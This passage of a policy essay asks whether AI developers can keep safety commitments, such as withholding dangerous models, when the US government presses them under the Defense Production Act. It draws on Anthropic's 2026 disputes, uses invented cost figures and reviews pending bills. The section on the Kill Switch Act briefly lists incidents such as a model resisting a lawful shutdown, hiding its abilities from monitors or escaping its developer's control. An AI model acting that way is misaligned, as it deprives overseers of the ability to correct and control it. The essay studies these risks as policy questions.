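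jhallard reads the February dispute as an "opening volley" and not an isolated quarrel over a contract. If so, the way Anthropic behaved in the first round may be a poor guide to how developers will behave after several more.

### When would a developer hold out?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who criticized Anthropic's change of policy, pointed out that people need to be able to rely on a commitment even when conditions are unfavorable. A commitment is credible if the developer will still have good reason to keep it under pressure. That depends on how much the developer values keeping it and how much it would lose by refusing the government.

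A small example shows how this works. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose a developer has promised to withhold a model, and an agency demands it. Keeping the promise is worth $2 billion to the developer: $1.2 billion for keeping a dangerous model out of use, and $0.8 billion for keeping the trust of employees and customers, who would be angry if it broke its word. Refusing costs the developer $0.5 billion in lost government business, whatever a court decides. If it also loses in court, it loses another $4 billion in penalties and lost customers.

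Refusing costs the developer $0.5 billion, plus another $4 billion if it loses in court. The developer refuses only if the expected cost is less than the value of keeping the promise.

| Situation | Value of keeping the promise | Chance of winning in court | Expected cost of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival will comply | $2 billion | 50% | $2.5 billion | Gives in |
| No rival will comply | $2 billion | 75% | $1.5 billion | Holds out |
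| A rival will comply | $0.8 billion | 75% | $1.5 billion | Gives in |
| A rival will comply, and the penalty for losing falls to $1 billion | $0.8 billion | 75% | $0.75 billion | Barely holds out |

With no rival, the developer needs a better than 62.5 percent chance of winning. If a rival will supply an equally dangerous model, refusing no longer keeps such a model out of use, so the only remaining benefit of refusing is the $0.8 billion of trust. The developer then needs an almost 93 percent chance of winning. But a rival can also lower the cost of refusing, because a government that can buy the same thing elsewhere has less reason to punish the developer.

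The example helps show how a change in circumstances would affect a developer's decision, although real developers can't quantify their principles this precisely and nobody knows the true odds in court. Vague wording, for instance, lowers the value of keeping a promise. If a company has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause, it can go ahead without clearly breaking its word, so it would lose less trust.

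Dependence on government business also affects how credible a developer's promise is. Dubach notes in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* that Lockheed now gets more than 90 percent of its revenue from government contracts, a change that took about 50 years. He expects AI developers to change faster. If refusing cost the developer in the example $2 billion in government business before any court ruled, it would have no financial reason to hold out even if it were certain to win.

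### If competition can end a promise, can a government?

Government pressure can be harsher than losing customers to competitors, because a government can prosecute a company's executives, cut off its exports and exclude it from public contracts. If Anthropic gave up a promise because of competition, it seems likely to give one up under government pressure too.

Pressure from competitors and pressure from a government can affect the reason for a promise differently. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company dropped its promise because "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead. A government's demand for a withheld model needn't make the promise pointless in this way. If nobody else has a similar model, refusing the demand keeps the model out of use.

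The timing also supports the reply, since Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms two days after the new policy took effect. A company taking the easiest path would have given in both times. The policy change also doesn't look like a reaction to Hegseth's ultimatum. According to Thomas, staff were discussing something like it as early as January 2025, and drafts close to the final version had circulated widely inside the company for at least three months.

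This reply is convincing for a model that is far ahead of all others, but much weaker when officials can point to a competitor, such as a Chinese project, because Anthropic has already accepted that kind of argument about commercial competition. The government can also back the argument with classified evidence and the threat of punishment. Competition and state pressure are therefore likely to occur together, which is when a promise that depends on what competitors do is weakest.

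### What Anthropic's refusal in February is worth

The refusal is the best evidence that a developer will accept large losses for a principle. Anthropic expected the Pentagon's measures to cost it billions of dollars. Within days, the Council on Foreign Relations reported that private companies had begun moving away from Anthropic's tools. Loyola University Chicago's *The Government’s Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* reports that some investors lobbied for a compromise, and asks what the company's principles would be worth if it compromised.

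Outsiders had expected Anthropic to refuse. Zvi reported in *Anthropic and the Department of War* that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave only a 14 percent chance that Anthropic would comply. They gave a 23 percent chance that the government would use the Defense Production Act and a 16 percent chance that it would designate the company a supply chain risk. The government chose the designation, the less likely of the two. The bettors predicted Anthropic's resolve much better than the government's response, which suggests that a developer can make its position credible but can't easily know the consequences of holding it.

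This evidence is limited because Anthropic was defending restrictions on a released model, and nobody had ordered it to do anything under the Act. It was also taking a stand at the time, not promising to take one later. Zvi, who credits Anthropic for the refusal, thinks there is much more hope for immediate stands than for promises of future ones. This seems right, because a company making a promise about a future model, unlike one taking a stand today, has to guess what it will be defending and who will be on its side.

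Anthropic behaved differently when it received an actual order. It complied with the Commerce Department's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the day it was issued, though it objected that the process was neither transparent nor fair.

The comparison isn't exact, because the June order restricted access to models. Obeying it broke no safety promise, and Anthropic said it believed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a proper legal process. The company might resist much harder if ordered to release something dangerous. Still, the episode suggests that it tends to obey a binding order first and argue afterward. That works for an order to switch a model off, but once the company has handed over a model's weights, it may be too late to argue.

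### Can a threat work if nobody carries it out?

Baker thinks a legal power can give the government enough leverage even when it goes unused, and he cites COVID-19 vaccine production as an example. The Biden administration seems to have achieved most of its aims by consulting companies and prioritizing certain contracts, without using the Defense Production Act's much broader allocation power. Biden had promised during his campaign to make full use of the Act, so companies knew what to expect.

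The invented example shows why a threat alone can work. Suppose no rival will comply and the developer has an even chance in court. If it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the government will carry out its threat, refusing has an expected cost of $1.3 billion, and the developer holds out. If it thinks the chance is 80 percent, the expected cost rises to $2.1 billion, and it gives in even though the government has issued no order. Rozenshtein likewise argued that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior.

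One objection is that Baker's example is weak evidence about a developer that thinks the government's project is dangerous, because the vaccine makers wanted to make vaccines and consultation is easy when both sides have the same goal. In February, Anthropic refused despite the threat, and the government apparently never used the Act. The government also struggled to defend its other threats. At a March hearing, the Pentagon appeared to retreat from Hegseth's sweeping ban on doing business with Anthropic, according to All Rise News' *Judge seems to doubt Pentagon's attempt to 'cripple' Anthropic is legal*.

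But a threat that fails against one company can still work on others. Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy expert at the Cato Institute, warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other companies how far the government was willing to go. Consistent with this, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in June, while Anthropic's models were offline. OpenAI may have had other reasons, and a request to delay a release is easier to accept than a demand for a dangerous model. Even so, a developer deciding whether to refuse the government now has an example of punishment to consider.

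Anthropic may also be more cautious next time. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome of the June dispute a "fragile truce." A company in that position has a lot to lose by refusing the next request, even if nobody repeats the threat.

### What if a rival says yes?

One company's refusal may only change which company supplies the government. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before Hegseth made his threat, and Rozenshtein thought this left Anthropic isolated. OpenAI soon signed its own deal. If Anthropic's refusal was meant to stop the military from using AI in certain ways, it probably achieved little.

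Anthropic's refusal did delay the government, though. A defense official had complained to Axios that Anthropic was "that good," and replacing a supplier takes months even when there is a reasonable substitute. A withheld model might have no substitute, in which case refusing to supply it could keep a dangerous ability out of use until a competitor caught up. At the current pace of AI development that might not take long, but a few months could be enough time to build better safeguards or for Congress to step in.

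A costly refusal might also persuade people outside the dispute that the danger is real, as GovAI thought a costly pause could. This would help only if other developers or lawmakers acted on that concern, and OpenAI instead signed a contract in February.

Some reasons for refusing don't depend on what rivals do. Thomas, the Anthropic employee, saw a moral case for not being the one who imposes a serious risk of extinction on the world, whatever anyone else does. A developer that holds this view has a reason to keep its promise even when a rival is ready to comply. NYU Stern's *The Cost of Conscience* argues that Anthropic's belief in guardrails is more than rhetoric, because the company trains Claude on a written set of ethical principles. That training is some evidence of conviction, but Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pause promise was about consequences, and a company that reasons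 this way will find it hard to ignore a rival that is willing to comply.

### A broken promise that nobody can see

All of this assumes that people would find out if a developer broke its promise. They might not if the government's order were classified. The developer could secretly hand the model to an agency, and to the public the model would still appear unreleased.

A developer has more reason to give in if its breach would stay secret. In the invented example, a developer with no willing rival and a 75 percent chance of winning in court refuses, because keeping its promise is worth $2 billion and refusing costs $1.5 billion. But $0.8 billion of that $2 billion is trust, which the developer wouldn't lose if nobody learned of the breach. Keeping the promise would then be worth only $1.2 billion, and the developer would give in. Zvi argues that public anger enforced Anthropic's old commitments,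 and people can't be angry about a breach they don't know about.

The government's use of the Defense Production Act is not very transparent, even when nothing is classified. Baker notes that the Commerce Department treats everything companies tell it in its industry surveys as confidential, and that the government's annual report on the Act mostly covers routine military use. He wanted Congress to require faster and more detailed reports in emergencies. In April 2020 President Trump publicly invoked the Act to keep meatpacking plants open. A year later, Baker was still unsure whether it had been used to pressure the companies, and a secret order would be far harder to reconstruct.

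Developers' own reports may not help readers much in judging whether promises were kept. GovAI complains that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. If a developer removes a passage for national security reasons, readers can't tell whether it described a broken promise or an ordinary detail about protecting the model from spies.

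Secrets of this size sometimes leak. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for future attacks. As far as anyone knows, this broke no promise, because Anthropic had never promised to keep Mythos from the government. But the reports show that the public can learn about an intelligence agency's use of a withheld model within a couple of months. Resignations might be another clue, though employees leave AI companies for many reasons, and those with clearances can't speak freely about why they left.

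Secrecy would hurt an honest developer as well. If it refused a classified order, it probably couldn't tell anyone, so it would face the consequences of refusing without earning any trust. It also couldn't prove that it had never received such an order, or that it had received one and kept its promise.

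## Should a developer be able to hold out against a government, and what would let it?

People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether a company should be able to refuse its own government. The question is partly theoretical for now, because very little in American law or in developers' own rules would help a company hold out. The main AI proposals of 2026 aim to make developers stop, and none would clearly prevent an agency from demanding a model that its developer had withheld.

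### Who should decide?

In February, the Pentagon took the position that the law should limit what the military does with AI, and that a supplier shouldn't add limits of its own. A good democratic argument for this is that voters can remove a president but not the executives of an AI company. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, a few unelected people at the company decided which organizations could use an unusually powerful hacking tool, although they may well have chosen sensibly.

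Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. He supports giving the government power to block models, despite "many huge problems," because he thinks it is "better than trusting the companies to accurately weigh the risks and benefits."

That is a better argument for overruling a decision to release a model than for overruling a decision to withhold one. A developer makes money by releasing models, so it has a reason to understate their dangers. If it concludes that a model is too dangerous to sell, it loses money, which makes the conclusion easier to believe. This isn't conclusive, though, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

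On the other side, Amodei argued in February that a lawful use can still be harmful. A government that could take the strongest models at will might also endanger its own citizens. Grabow complains that presidents have used the Defense Production Act to subsidize industries they favor. Less than two weeks before the midterm elections, Roll Call reported that money under the Act was going to energy projects backed by Republicans. A president who secretly had the world's best hacking model could do much more harm than one who subsidized a pipeline, because the model could be used against domestic opponents as well as foreign ones.

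Both sides have a point, partly because they tend to have different demands in mind. Elected officials should decide what the military does, which puts a contractor in an awkward position if it wants to restrict a product the military already uses. An order to supply a withheld model, or to finish building one, goes further, because it makes the company take part in something it thinks is dangerous. Drug regulators can forbid a company to sell a medicine, but they don't ordinarily make it sell one it believes will kill people. Under a similar rule for AI, a dangerous model could be supplied only if both its developer and the government agreed.

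Under this rule, a refusal might be disastrous if an enemy were using an equally strong model to attack American hospitals and only the withheld model could find the flaws in time. This is a reason to allow an override in extreme cases, but also to make officials prove their case to a judge first.

The case for letting Congress decide is also strong. Its members are elected too, and a president who relies on ambiguous wording in a 1950 law isn't obviously carrying out the voters' wishes. Congress could decide in public, before a crisis, which demands a developer must obey. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found that this year's House and Senate defense bills both reflect efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

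The usual objection is that Congress is too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing an AI safety bill, which her sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. At the end of November, Amodei was still outlining what a federal law should contain.

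### Would the bills to amend the Act help?

The main proposal to change the Defense Production Act is H.R. 7688, which Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced with four colleagues from both parties in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes the bill's emergency conditions as limits on the Act's priority power. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) attaches those conditions only to the use of Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market.

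The president can already do this only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defense. Under the bill, the president would also have to be responding to one of these:

- a national emergency that the president has declared
- a natural disaster that the president has declared under the main disaster relief law
- a public health emergency that the health secretary has determined to exist

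The controls would end after a year, unless the president told Congress that an extension of up to 180 days was essential.

These conditions would matter if the government tried to ration a model among ordinary customers, but they wouldn't affect a rated order to supply one agency. They therefore wouldn't stop any of the six demands, which are for priority access, lifted usage restrictions, a withheld model, stripped safeguards, retraining and a resumed training run.

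The president can currently use Title I's main powers when it is "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. The bill would also delete "or appropriate," which might help a developer slightly, because it could then argue that an agency wanted its model but didn't need it. But the president would still judge what was necessary, and courts would probably defer.

Other parts of the bill would weaken a developer's position. Agencies could waive regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. The rule that lets a company refuse to supply something it doesn't sell is only a regulation, so a developer withholding a model could lose one of its better defenses. The Commerce Department can already override that rule, but the bill would put the power to waive it in the statute. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order from $10,000 to $100,000,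 which is still trivial for a leading developer.

A House committee approved the bill unanimously in April. On June 16, Davidson submitted much the same text as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) has the same emergency conditions, time limit and higher fine. The Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the House floor, so submitting one doesn't guarantee a vote. Neither version had become law by the end of November, when the Act was still in force under its short extension.

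Congress could do much more for developers by adding a provision that Title I doesn't require a company to supply a product it has never sold, or to create or alter a product. This would stop demands for a withheld model, for retraining and for a resumed training run. It would probably also stop an agency from demanding that a developer train away a model's refusals. It wouldn't affect priority access, and it would leave the dispute over usage restrictions largely unchanged. The provision would also have to make clear that lending a model to a few testers isn't selling it, or developers would lose the protection by testing carefully. Davidson's changes to Title I don't include a provision like this.

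### Laws that would make developers stop

Amodei's November essay proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It would let the government block internal training and use as well as public releases. Amodei wants a well-defined process for this, "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls."

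None of the six demands would violate most of these principles. A power to block a training run doesn't limit the government's power to order one. The proposed waiting period comes closer to limiting it, because for 60 to 90 days nobody could use a much stronger model to improve its successors. Amodei says a qualified agency could lengthen the wait, and he mentions no power to shorten it. The wait could slow a government that had ordered a developer to resume training and wanted the developer's newest model to help. But an agency could still take that model and use it for hacking.

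Lifland's estimates suggest that some of these delays matter much more than others. He calculates that a 60-to-90-day wait on every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks Anthropic's six-week training delay pushed back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continued. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial," because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland is right, ordering Anthropic to restart early would have gained the government very little time. The order could still have done harm, because the company wanted those weeks for safety work.

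Anthropic had already asked in June for governments to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm," with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft bill that Politico published on October 16 put the June proposals into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as adding that the bill left out some of what Anthropic ultimately wants.

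The draft would make it hard for the government to block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

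As reported, the draft would protect a developer from a government that wanted it to stop, but not from one that wanted it to go ahead. It would block none of the six demands. It might even weaken developers' promises, because it would override some state laws on public disclosure, possibly including California's requirement that developers publish their safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic has said it will rewrite this part.

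The draft would require officials to convince a judge before they block a model. Congress could apply the same requirement before officials take a model that its developer has withheld. This wouldn't stop a demand backed by good evidence, but it would give the developer a hearing before it handed over anything it couldn't get back.

### The Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on July 23 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system shut down. The department could do so only after a serious incident. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), serious incidents include a model resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, pursuing goals its developer didn't intend, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.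 A company that ignored a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The developer could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

This bill wouldn't stop any of the six demands either. It covers companies that already offer their models to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them, so it might not cover a model that a developer had kept to itself. It would also require a company that received a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights. Keeping the weights makes sense for investigating what went wrong, but the requirement would stop the developer from deleting a dangerous model that an agency might later demand.

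### Would a legal duty to pause bind the government as a customer?

A legal duty to pause would bind the government as a customer only if Congress wrote it that way. The Kill Switch Act has no exception for government users, so if a developer shut down a model on its own servers, an agency using it there would lose access too. But an agency running its own copy on a classified network might be able to keep using the model. The Act wouldn't cover the agency, which doesn't meet the threshold of $500 million a year in revenue from selling AI.

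The bill would require developers to be able to cut off their users, which is what the Pentagon at first feared from Anthropic. Congress would have to either give developers a switch that works on military systems or exempt those systems. An exemption would let the government keep using a model that everyone else had to stop using.

Suppose instead that Congress prohibited developers from supplying any model that failed a safety test. The prohibition would apply to sales to the Pentagon unless Congress made an exception. If the Pentagon then demanded such a model under the Defense Production Act, the developer would face two conflicting federal laws. Courts often favor the newer and more specific law, but they first try to reconcile the two, and a judge might decide that Congress hadn't meant to limit military orders. Congress could avoid this problem by stating that the prohibition covers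 government agencies and overrides the Act.

The law would also be hard to enforce. The Justice Department would be unlikely to prosecute a developer for giving the Pentagon what it had ordered, so the law might need to let someone outside the executive branch sue. Amodei opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and wrote that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. But the Defense Production Act protects companies that obey orders under it, so a company that handed over a dangerous model under such an order might still be immune unless Congress changed that Act as well.

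A well-written duty could stop a government from demanding that a developer provide a withheld model, remove safeguards, resume a training run, or retrain a model in a way that made it fail the test. It wouldn't stop demands for priority access to a safe model or for the removal of usage restrictions unrelated to the test. A mere power to block models would do much less, because officials in the same government that wanted the model could lift the block.

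### What a company can do alone

A company can't exempt itself from the law, and its executives would risk prison by keeping a promise to disobey a valid order. But it can make itself harder for a government to persuade quietly, and improve its chances in court.

| Measure | Demands it would help against | What it would not stop | Has a leading developer done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework clause on government orders | Requests for a withheld model, stripped safeguards or resumed training | A valid order | None is known to have |
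| Promise to disclose or contest orders | Legally doubtful orders, especially for a withheld model's weights, retraining or resumed training | An order that a court upholds; secrecy rules could block disclosure | None is known to have; Anthropic has sued over other measures |
| Board or trust approval | Quiet deals over a withheld model or resumed training | A valid order, or a board that changes the rule | Only in part |
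| Contract terms | Lifted restrictions, stripped safeguards and retraining of a model the agency already uses | An order that overrides the contract; a demand for a different model | Yes, for usage restrictions |

None of these measures would stop priority access, which developers have little safety reason to resist.

A company could state in its framework that it treats government agencies like any other customer and will not give them a withheld model without a binding legal order. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has such a clause. The clause would be much stronger if the company also promised to publish any weakening of its framework 60 days before acting on it. The company then couldn't quietly rewrite the clause on the day it gave an agency the model. An official could still ask for the model, but employees and the public would have two months to object.

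A developer's promise to contest government orders should treat orders for a model's weights differently from orders for access, because a developer that wins in court can't cut off an agency that already has a copy of the weights. The developer should promise to ask a judge for an emergency ruling before handing over the weights. If the judge refused, the developer would probably have to comply. The promise would still make it harder for nervous managers to give in before a court had considered the order.

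Secrecy rules could stop a developer from keeping a promise to disclose. Some internet companies have tried to get around such rules by regularly publishing a statement that they have received no secret orders, and removing it if they do. An AI developer could try this too, but a court might treat the missing statement as an illegal disclosure. Outside evaluators might also notice that an agency was using a withheld model. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have roughly the access of an employee. On a classified project, they would need clearances and couldn't speak publicly.

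Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already veto some Risk Reports, but no rule requires its consent before the company gives a withheld model to a government. Under such a rule, officials would have to persuade trustees whose job is to protect the company's public mission. The rule would be safer in the corporate charter than in the safety framework, since changing a charter normally requires a shareholder vote. That protection is limited, because Anthropic went public in November and its new shareholders might prefer a government contract to keeping the rule.

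Contract terms have the best record so far, since the military used Claude under Anthropic's two restrictions before the Pentagon decided to challenge them. Such terms would be stronger if the developer kept the model on its own servers, monitored its use and could end access for a breach. But the Pentagon now wants "any lawful use" terms in all its AI contracts, and the D.C. Circuit has let it exclude a company that refused them.

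A developer could also delete what an agency might demand, such as copies of a model that lack refusal training or the partly trained versions left over from a halted run. The agency couldn't then obtain them, though it might still order the company to make them again. The developer would have to delete them before an order arrived, because destroying them afterward could be a crime. It would also lose versions it needs for safety testing, and perhaps a model that cost billions of dollars to train.
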